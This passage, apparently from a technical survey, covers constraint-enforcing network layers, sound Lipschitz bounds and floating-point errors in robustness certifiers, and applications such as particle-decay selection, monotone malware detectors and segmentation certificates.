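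Both results are affine, but only the first is monotone. POLICE chooses the state that holds at the majority of corners and breaks ties in favour of "on", so it would produce the falling line. Balestriero and LeCun note that other rules would also work. A rule based on the unit's average input, which is −0.15 here, would produce the rising line.

An affine function has the same slope everywhere, so its slope at one point is enough to check monotonicity throughout the region and find the exact Lipschitz constant there. During training, a penalty at that point acts on the whole region. But the network can't fit any curve inside the region, so the method is best for small regions or for relations known to be linear.

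POLICE guarantees nothing outside the region, and its shifts also change the output there. In the toy example, lowering the offset by 0.2 raises the output at x = 2 from 1 to 1.6, and the function still decreases beyond x = 1.2.

The shifts are part of every training step, so gradient descent can adapt the other weights to them. After training, the designer adds them to the stored offsets, so the network runs at normal speed. Balestriero and LeCun measured training steps 1.4 to 6.6 times as long as usual when the region was a simplex, which has only one more corner than it has dimensions. A box in 20 dimensions has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) corners, and passing them all through the network at every step would take as much work as passing through 1,024 batches of 1,024 examples.

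For a box, a designer could avoid most of this work with a shortcut that the published method doesn't include. Once the earlier layers are affine in the box, each unit's input is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. The designer can calculate its range from these and the box's centre and half-widths, as in the first layer of interval bound propagation. For 20 inputs, passing 21 suitable points through the network is enough to find the weights and the constant.

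### Several regions at once

Applying POLICE to two separate regions can also make the network affine between them. The inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex set, so if both regions have the same pattern, every point on a line between them has it too. For example, the toy network has the same pattern from 0.2 to 0.4 as from 0.6 to 0.8, so it must also be affine from 0.4 to 0.6.

*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) prevents this by giving each region a different pattern. Shifting the offsets isn't always enough. Suppose a unit computes wx + b with w positive, and it should be on for x from 0 to 1 but off from 2 to 3. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second requires b ≤ −3w, so no offset satisfies both. mPOLICE therefore changes the weights too. It chooses a state for each unit in each region and flips a few states if two regions have identical patterns. It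 then solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to each layer that produces those states.

In one experiment, a network learned the sine function under two constraints. Its output had to equal sin(π/3), about 0.87, from π/3 to 3π/4, and be at most −0.5 from 4π/3 to 7π/4. Once the network is affine in each interval, checking the constraints at the endpoints is enough. Enforcing the constraints reduced the violation from 0.026 to 0.0008 but raised the mean squared error outside the intervals from 0.0044 to 0.0072. Enforcement took 14 seconds, after 47 seconds of ordinary training.

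The remaining violation arises because mPOLICE builds in only the affine behaviour. It uses a penalty to move the outputs at the corners towards the required values, and stops once the violation is within a chosen tolerance. A designer should therefore check the corners after the last adjustment.

Ataei and colleagues also placed two square regions almost touching, which approximates a constraint on a non-convex region. In their classification and regression examples, enforcement increased training time by about 5% to 25%. The time for each enforcement step rose rapidly with network depth and width. Their scaling tests stopped at 8 layers and 64 units per layer, so the method is unproven on large networks.

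### Output layers that enforce limits

Some requirements concern the outputs themselves, such as a robot's speed limit near an obstacle. A final layer can correct any output that breaks such a limit. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, handle requirements of the form l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x), where y is the network's output and the matrix A and the limits l and u may depend on the input. Their layer returns

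y + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The brackets contain the amount by which y breaks each limit, and A⁺ converts those amounts into a change in y. Suppose the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, and the network returns y = (3, 5). Then A = (−1, 1) and u = 0, so Ay = 2, which is 2 over the limit. The layer subtracts 2·(−½, ½) from y and returns (4, 4).

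Min and Azizan prove that a universal approximator with this layer added can still approximate every continuous function that obeys the limits, provided that A varies continuously with the input. The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than the network has outputs.

In the first test, a network with the layer learned a function with one input from 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2, with limits that applied from −2 to 2. Its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty. Much of the gain probably comes from the limits, which provide information about regions without data. In a second test, the network learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. It satisfied every constraint and reached an average objective of −14.10 in 7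 milliseconds, compared with −14.28 in 1,182 milliseconds for a conventional solver.

Limiting a network's output at each input separately doesn't make the network monotone or Lipschitz, because those properties compare outputs at different inputs. But if a single-output network is already monotone, clipping its output between two monotone limits keeps it monotone. The same holds for a K-Lipschitz network and K-Lipschitz limits. Limits that start or stop abruptly can make the output jump. For example, requiring the toy network's output to be at least 1 from x = 1 to x = 3, with no limit elsewhere, makes it drop from 1 to 0 just beyond x = 3.

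With several outputs, HardNet's correction can amplify changes because it moves an output parallel to the boundaries of the limits already satisfied, rather than to the nearest permitted point. If two boundaries meet at 30 degrees, this can double the size of a change. Moving to the nearest point of a fixed convex region never amplifies a change, so it is safer when the network also needs an ℓ2 certificate.

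The layer can also slow learning. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes HardNet's outputs as saturating at the boundary. With a lower limit of 1, for example, raw outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 both become 1, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the raw output.

### More constraints than outputs

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes HardNet's restriction on the number of constraints. If the network's output breaks a constraint, CAffNet's layer goes through every combination of constraints that contains no more constraints than the network has outputs. For each combination, it moves the output to where the constraints' boundaries meet. It then discards any result that breaks another constraint and keeps the closest of the rest. If the boundaries meet in a line or plane instead of a point, a second network helps choose the position on it.

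They compared the methods on small optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. HardNet's conditions do not hold for these problems, so its violations are expected.

| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Equalities violated | Time for 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −0.349 | 0% | 25.7 s |
| Network with a penalty | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
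| HardNet with a penalty | −0.318 | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 1.30 s |
| CAffNet-Lite | −0.343 | 0% | 0.71 s |

CAffNet is over 700 times slower than HardNet because of the number of constraint combinations it tries. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 11 constraints, which have 1,023 combinations of up to five. The Lite version tries only single constraints and combinations of exactly five, 473 in total.

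In a simulation of a wheeled robot avoiding three obstacles, CAffNet broke no constraints, while HardNet broke 2.6% of them and hit obstacles, but CAffNet's control cost was almost twice as high. When Zhao and colleagues added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle, so it is better to train with the layer in place.

CAffNet's output can also jump when two permitted points are equally close and a slight change in the input changes which one is selected. A network with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CAffNet is unsuitable when the output must also be stable.

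Other layers repeat a simpler correction until the output is close enough to satisfying the constraints. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) approaches the nearest point of a convex region by alternating between two sets that are each easy to project onto. After finitely many steps, the output meets the equalities exactly but the inequalities only approximately. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to curved constraints. Each iteration replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current output and takes a damped step towards satisfying them. The violation provably shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration if the constraints are sufficiently regular.

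With either method, a designer can tighten each inequality by the permitted error, so that an output that misses the tightened limit by no more than that error still meets the original one. The program should also measure the remaining violation for every prediction and use a safe fallback if the violation is too large.

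## Checking that the guarantee survives computer arithmetic

The certificates in the earlier sections are theorems about real numbers, but neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant binary digits. Float16 keeps 11, float32 keeps 24 and float64 keeps 53 (roughly 3, 7 and 16 decimal digits). Rounding can break a certificate because the program that computes the Lipschitz constant may understate it, or because the running network may compute a slightly different function from the one in the theorem.

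A small example shows how large the second effect can be. The function

ReLU(x + B) − B, with B = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216,

equals x for every x above −B, so it is 1-Lipschitz there. But just above 2²⁴, float32 can store only even numbers. The computed output is therefore 0 at x = 0.9 and 2 at x = 1.1, a change ten times larger than a 1-Lipschitz function allows. Suppose the predicted class changes at a score of 1. At x = 1.1 the computed score is 1 above that threshold, which gives a certified radius of 1, but the answer changes only 0.1 away.

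### Bounding a layer's norm from the right side

Programs usually approximate a matrix's spectral norm with the power method. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, which turns it towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. M stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. As Brau and colleagues point out, stopping early understates the Lipschitz constant, which makes the certified radius too large because the certificate divides by that constant.

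Gram iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm from above. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) repeatedly replace the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares its spectral norm each time. They then compute the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and take one square root for each iteration. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is a valid upper bound after any number of iterations.

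Let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, whose spectral norm is 3. Starting from v = (1, 1), the power method's first estimate is √13/√2 ≈ 2.55. One iteration turns v into (9, 4) and raises the estimate to 2.86. Gram iteration's first estimate is the Frobenius norm of M, √13 ≈ 3.61. One iteration gives the diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 4, whose Frobenius norm is √97 ≈ 9.85. The new estimate is the square root of that norm, 3.14.

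| Iterations | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

If a designer divides M by 2.86 to make it 1-Lipschitz, its norm is really 1.05, and such excesses multiply from layer to layer.

The power method's estimate also depends on the starting vector. If it starts from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 2 forever. A random starting vector is unlikely to cause this, but one close to (0, 1) needs many iterations. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while the power method had not converged after 2,000.

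Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, so each step takes more computation, but this matters little for a finished network because the norms need computing only once. The entries also grow very quickly. Without rescaling, the 3 in the example would become 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ after 12 iterations. Programs therefore scale the matrix down at each step and undo the rescaling at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) notes that without this final correction, the result would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply the method at each frequency of the Fourier transform and take the largest result. Their proof covers convolutions that wrap around at the image's edges, but most networks pad the edges with zeros.

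### Errors in a published certifier

A guarantee based on a correct formula can still fail if the program that applies the formula is wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the certifier published with GloRo.

The first was in the power method, where the program added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before rescaling it, to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, the vector is shorter than 10⁻⁹, so it shrinks at every step instead of returning to length 1, and the estimated norm is too low.

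To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. Yet the program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682 of those images.

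The second flaw was that the program skipped every class that tied for the highest score when comparing the predicted class with the others. If all the scores were equal, it had no classes left to compare and certified the input at any radius, even though a tie lies exactly on a decision boundary. The third flaw came from rounding. For weights around 10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything. Exact arithmetic would have prevented only this last flaw.

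Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that proves that code meets a written specification. Their specification requires the program to certify an output only if no input within the radius would change the class. The program uses Gram iteration, calculates with exact fractions and rounds square roots upwards. Between iterations, it shortens matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds the resulting error to the bound.

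Despite this rigour, the new program certified almost as many images as the GloRo program. At radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of MNIST test images, compared with 95.76% for GloRo on the same network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, it certified 46.12%, which was 0.30 points lower than GloRo's figure. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the constants, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

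The verified program handles only dense ReLU networks without offsets, and its proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The restriction to dense networks is serious on CIFAR-10, where the one tested had a clean accuracy of only 57.7%. The specification also assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't cover rounding in the network itself.

### Rounding in the running network

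Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, but the slack does not always absorb rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched close to decision boundaries and found 30 false certificates from the verified program for each of three image networks in each of float16, float32 and float64. The inputs were specially constructed, not test images.

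Someone who controls the weights can also produce false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray added between 1 million and 4 million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the output, much as in the example with B. Float32 then stores those units only to the nearest sixteenth or quarter. The certifier's Lipschitz bound doesn't change, because it uses only the weights. At the standard radii, this gave false certificates for 24 test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10.

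Murray's corrected condition for certifying radius ε is

computed margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

for every rival class. L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. E₁ limits the rounding error in that difference at the tested input, and E₂ limits it everywhere in the ball. The argument has three steps.

1. The exact margin at the tested input is at least the computed margin minus E₁.
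2. Moving the input by up to ε lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε.
3. The computed margin at the new input is at least the exact margin there minus E₂.

The condition needs both error terms because the Lipschitz bound applies only to the exact network. In the example with B, each error can be as large as 1, so a computed margin of 1 does not guarantee any robustness.

The program computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds a new error proportional to the size of its inputs. A sum of n products has a relative error of up to about n·u, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻¹¹ in float16. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, so n·u is 0.0002 in float32 but 1.5 in float16, where the possible error is larger than the numbers themselves. The method certified nothing in float16 on any network, while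 in float64 the correction removed no certificates.

In float32, the correction lowers the certified radius by (E₁ + E₂)/L. Averaged over test inputs and rival classes, this reduction was about 8% of the test radius on EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and 109% on CIFAR-10. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image at radius 0.141 therefore requires a margin that would certify a radius of about 0.29 in exact arithmetic. The two networks have the same hidden layers, but CIFAR-10 images have an ℓ2 length of about 29, compared with 10 for the characters, which increases the rounding error. The CIFAR-10 test radius is also half as large, so the same error takes up a larger share of it.

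The table shows certified robust accuracy. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST-Balanced has 47 classes of characters.

| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
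| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and measured how far the float32 values were from the float64 ones. Replacing part of the worst-case allowance with these measurements recovered more than half of the loss on CIFAR-10. This method suits evaluation before release better than live use, because every input needs a second run.

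The new program rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It also runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven allowance for rounding, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 constants from many hours to 20 seconds.

Rounding can do even more damage to verifiers that propagate bounds through the network. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41% to 3% when it accounted for float32 rounding, although Murray's test undercounted that rounding.

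Murray checked the mathematics with Rocq, a proof assistant, but not the 2,000 lines of Python that apply it. The program handles only dense ReLU networks, and the theory doesn't yet cover hardware that merges several operations into one. Other kinds of certificate have similar problems. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show a case where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 despite an adversarial example at distance 0.8. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for networks as deployed.

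Monotonicity is less fragile, because rounding to the nearest floating-point number can make two different values equal but never reverses their order. A network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations therefore stays monotone in floating point, as long as the computer adds the terms in the same order for both inputs. The Lipschitz-plus-line construction lacks this protection, because where its output should be flat, a rising line and a falling network cancel, and rounding can leave tiny decreases.

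### What low-precision training does to the constant

LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, so its claimed constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, as Brau and colleagues warn. Part of the error comes from storing the weights, because bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps only 8 significant binary digits. The rotation matrix in the earlier Cayley example has entries of 0.6 and 0.8, which bfloat16 stores as 0.6016 and 0.8008, so the stored matrix stretches every input by 0.16%. Thirty-two such layers would stretch inputs by 5%, and radii computed with a constant of 1 could be 5% too large.

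This part is easy to fix. An evaluator can bound the norm of each layer's final stored weights with Gram iteration in float64 and use the product of these bounds as the Lipschitz constant, so it no longer matters how precise the training was.

Rounding while the network runs is harder to handle. A bfloat16 score between 8 and 16 can be off by 0.03, so the gap between two such scores can be off by 0.06, almost a third of the margin needed for radius 36/255. Many chips reduce this error by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products in float32, but Murray leaves the analysis of such chips to future work. For now, if its certificates matter, a network trained in 16 bits should run in float32 or float64, and the certificates should allow for rounding.

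### Before accepting a certificate

Whoever accepts a certificate should ask four questions.

- **Which bound?** Each layer's norm needs an upper bound, so a power-method estimate is not enough. For a convolution, the bound must also match how the network treats the edges of the image.
- **Which arithmetic?** The certificate should name the number format in which the network will run and subtract an allowance for rounding in that format. A certificate for float32 says nothing about a float16 copy.
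- **Which code?** If nobody has formally verified the certifier, two quick tests would have exposed the bugs in GloRo's. Repeatedly halving one ReLU layer's weights and offsets while doubling the next layer's weights should not increase any radius, and an input with tied top scores should get a radius of zero.
- **Which weights?** The constant must come from the exact file that will be deployed, after any compression, merging of layers or change of format. A checksum recorded with the certificate lets anyone confirm that the file is the same.

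## What the guarantees deliver on real data

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout a ball of inputs, but not that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues make this point with a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer and so has an unlimited certified radius everywhere. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier is wrong 90% of the time. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but it can't be measured on new inputs after deployment because their true labels are unknown.

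An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a valid certificate. Suppose the toy classifier should receive x = 1.9, which belongs to class A, but an attacker changes it to 3. The score at 3 is 0, which is 1 below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly outputs B, and the Lipschitz constant of 2 gives that output a certified radius of 0.5.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

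Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Users can't tell from a certificate whether somebody has tampered with an input, so they consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal. Published radii also help attackers, who can skip the region where no change of answer is possible. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, though this can't stop an attacker who can compute the radii from the network's weights. Their broadest worry is that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections.

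Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they think the false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how people behave.

The usefulness of a certificate depends largely on whether the size of the change to the input can be limited. If an attacker can move an input by at most 0.5, and the received input has a certified radius above 0.5, then the original input lies inside the certified ball and has the same predicted class, so the attack has not affected the answer. This argument fails for the toy attack only because that attack moved the input by 1.1. Someone who uploads a file to a website can change it as much as they like, so a certificate gives little security there. A certificate is much more useful for a pressure gauge with a known tolerance, which limits the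 error in the reading.

Control systems offer many such cases. Wei and colleagues train two Lipschitz networks together, a controller and a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a machine is from its target state. They assume a known limit on the disturbance in each state, then prove that the Lyapunov function keeps falling under every disturbance within that limit until the machine is close to its target.

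For example, suppose a machine's position x, measured from its target, changes at rate −x + d, where the disturbance d is between −0.1 and 0.1. Then x² changes at a rate of at most −2x² + 0.2|x|, which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.1. The machine therefore always ends up within about 0.1 of its target.

The problem of correctness doesn't arise in the same way here, because staying near the target is itself the goal. The Lipschitz limit also barely restricts the Lyapunov function, since multiplying the function by a small positive number reduces its slope without affecting the proof. Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, including a quadrotor and a robot arm. On a real machine, the proof would depend on the accuracy of the equations of motion and the assumed disturbance limit.

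### Blur, fog and other changes outside the ball

Many everyday changes to a photograph are far larger than the certified radius. For example, brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 is an ℓ2 change about 39 times the usual radius of 36/255, yet the object remains easy to recognise. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise notes that blur, rotation and changes in lighting preserve the true label even when their norms are large. Because the certificate does not cover such changes, only testing can show how the network handles them.

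*CTBENCH* (2024) took networks trained with IBP-based methods and tested them on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, which contain standard test images with artificial corruptions absent from the training data. Certified training generally helped with local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, but the networks did poorly with changes in brightness and contrast, which affect the whole image. Networks that ranked higher in certified accuracy did not reliably rank higher on corrupted images.

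These results look better than they are because the study divides each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified network, trained with MTL-IBP, had a clean accuracy of 54.3%, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary network. Even if a corruption did not affect the certified network, the ordinary one would classify more images correctly unless it lost over 40% of its correct answers. At 2/255, the certified network's clean accuracy was 78.8%, so that threshold was only 14%.

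In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured the average certified radius of randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10-C, counting wrong answers as zero. At the highest severity, the radius fell by up to about 55% on a group of corruptions (fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast). Other robust networks remained accurate on these images, so the images were still readable. Smoothing coped much better with fine-grained noise, perhaps because its training images contain that kind of noise. Adding more varied patterns to the training images improved the average radius on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 18% over other methods.

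Adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates, show a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies from *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) for an ordinary network and one trained against ℓ∞ changes.

| Images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.8% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 68.4% |
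| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 80.2% | 19.0% | 25.9% |
| Defocus blur | 59.9% | 77.7% | 6.3% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 62.9% | 82.3% | 13.0% | 33.5% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 41.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Contrast | 36.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 12.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.8% | 73.8% | 15.0% | 33.4% |

Adversarial training greatly improved average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it made accuracy much worse on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy for all fifteen corruptions, including fog, though accuracy on corrupted images was still low.

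None of these studies measured 1-Lipschitz networks. Such a network's Lipschitz constant holds for every input, so a certificate computed for a foggy photograph is valid. However, the prediction may be wrong or the margin small. Artificial corruptions are a poor substitute for data from a new camera or hospital, which can change both how the images look and what they contain. A designer who expects such changes should collect labelled examples from the new source and measure clean and certified accuracy on them separately.

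### Differences between classes

The guarantee can hold far less often for one class than it does on average. If a network certifies 90% of the images in one class and 30% in another of equal size, its certified accuracy is 60%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the cat class was much more vulnerable to attack than other CIFAR-10 classes, although every class had the same number of training images. Ordinary networks also had gaps between classes, but adversarial training tended to widen them.

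Certified classifiers can also have higher error on some classes than on others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) applied randomised smoothing to CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Clean and certified errors were both high for cats and dogs, and relatively low for cars and ships.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 adversarially trained networks. "Cat" was the least robust class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "automobile" was the most robust in 10. Networks that were more robust overall tended to have larger gaps in robustness between classes.

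Shah and colleagues describe their scores as certified, but this is doubtful. The scores depend on the margin between class probabilities, and the temperature that Shah and colleagues tune changes this margin without moving any decision boundary. The scores are therefore better evidence of which classes have small margins than of how far an input can move without changing the predicted class.

The designer can calculate certified accuracy for each class from the existing results for individual images. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so its certified accuracy has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. If one class matters most, such as pedestrians for a self-driving car, the designer should set a separate minimum certified accuracy for it.

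### What monotonicity improves, and what it leaves open

There is little evidence that a monotonicity constraint makes predictions more accurate on new data from the same source. The error on Boston house prices fell in the COMET experiments, but Alif and Afrin's constrained and unconstrained networks performed almost equally well on six tabular tasks. The tabular benchmarks discussed earlier did not include an unconstrained network for comparison.

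The benefit is clearer where data are sparse. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* describes networks trained on noisy points from a rising curve, with no data at the ends of the range. Over ten random starts, the unconstrained networks fitted the noise and behaved unpredictably beyond the data, where their outputs sometimes fell. The monotone Lipschitz networks were smoother, and their outputs never fell. The constraint helped in the regions without data, but the researchers already knew that the true curve was rising. If they had imposed the wrong direction, the guarantee would have made the networks follow it in those regions too.

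Monotonicity guarantees one narrow kind of fairness: nobody gets a worse score for improving a constrained feature while everything else stays the same. This guarantee doesn't limit differences between groups in scores or error rates. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* notes that an earlier investigation found racial bias in the COMPAS risk scores, but it reports only its own models' accuracy and size on that dataset, so the results don't show whether the constraint reduced the bias.

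A correct direction also leaves the size of an effect open. A model that adds one dollar to a house's price for each extra square metre is monotone, as is one that adds a million. The Lipschitz-plus-line construction limits the slope from above, and a small change also gives it a lower limit. If the network g has slopes between −λ and λ, then

f(x) = g(x) + (λ + α)·x

has slopes between α and 2λ + α. A designer who knows that an effect is at least α can therefore build in this minimum, provided that it really holds throughout the input range.

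### Selecting particle decays at CERN

The LHCb experiment at CERN records far more data than it can store, so software must decide immediately which proton collisions to keep. Kitouni and colleagues built a monotone Lipschitz network to recognise the decays of particles containing a beauty or charm quark. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before decaying, and their decay products carry a lot of sideways momentum.

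Extreme distances and momenta come more often from background effects, such as collisions with the detector, than from the particles of interest. An unconstrained network therefore learned to reject candidates that had travelled unusually far. But physicists want to keep such candidates, because an unexpectedly long-lived particle could be a discovery. They can't put every possible discovery into the training data, so they required the score never to fall as distance or momentum rises.

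Here the requirement was a decision about what to look for rather than a claim about which candidates were most likely to be genuine. Enforcing it lowered overall efficiency (the share of genuine decays kept) by a few percentage points. But efficiency stayed almost constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while the unconstrained network's efficiency fell at long lifetimes. A comparison based only on simulated test data would have favoured the unconstrained network.

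The Lipschitz bound met a separate need, because calibration changes slightly alter the measurements while the detector is running. The network has only four inputs and three layers of 20 units, and it ran four times as fast as the boosted trees then used by default. LHCb was using it to select data in 2022. The accuracy figures come from simulations. Monotonicity also makes it easier for background with extreme values to pass. It guarantees only that a greater distance or momentum cannot by itself lower the score, not that the network will keep any particular discovery.

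### Malware that hides behind harmless features

Many malware detectors examine a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests. Attackers can evade these detectors by adding harmless-looking code. Suppose a detector gives 2 points for a suspicious feature and −0.5 for each harmless one, and flags any app with a positive total. If an attacker adds four harmless features to an app with one suspicious feature, the total falls to zero and the detector no longer flags the app.

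A monotone detector prevents this because adding features can never lower its score, so a flagged app stays flagged however much its author adds. This guarantee needs no norm or radius. It also suits many real attacks, because removing features may break the malware. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) describes the original proposal, in which Incer and colleagues (2018) combined a monotone classifier with features that an attacker can only add, or only remove. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves a partial converse, that with suitable processing of the features, any classifier that is robust in this sense can be expressed as a monotone one.

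The drawback is that harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the detection rate of Incer and colleagues' detector fell by about 13%. Herzog and colleagues reduced this loss with a new design, MalSets. It turns each feature's text into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position across all the features, and combines these maxima into a score using non-negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so the score can't fall.

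They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating the detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100% is perfect. The last column is the share of detected malware that escaped the unconstrained detector under the strongest attack.

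| Type of detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Escaped the unconstrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% |

No detected malware escaped any of the monotone detectors. When only the output layer of the ordinary network was made non-negative, all the malware it detected could still escape, because attackers could lower the values entering that layer. This version's F1 was only 17.5%.

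Herzog and colleagues also tested a case where attackers alter every malicious app and the altered apps enter the monthly updates. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to between 30% and 37%, depending on the strength of the attack, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. If attackers alter only a small share of the malware, the unconstrained version may still be the better choice.

The guarantee also covers only malware that the detector flags, and an F1 of 38.4% means many missed apps, false alarms or both. A monotone detector can't avoid some of these errors. If a harmless app contains all of a malicious app's features that the detector can use, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high. This affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it could use every feature. Being able to use new features is especially helpful in this field,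 because 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year.

The guarantee does not cover attackers who can remove or disguise features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers had the highest verified accuracy against insertions, but networks trained against both insertions and deletions were more robust against unrestricted attacks.

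### Labelling every pixel in a street scene

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) trained Lipschitz networks for this task and certified 1,024 × 1,024 street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset in under 0.1 seconds each. This was about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, with comparable certificates. Randomised smoothing needs thousands of evaluations per frame, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

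The certificate gives the smallest share of pixels that could remain correct after any ℓ2 change of size ε. Each correct pixel has its own certified radius, calculated from its margin. A change can make several of these pixels wrong at once only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε². The program therefore sorts the pixels by radius and counts how many, starting with the smallest radius, fit within that limit.

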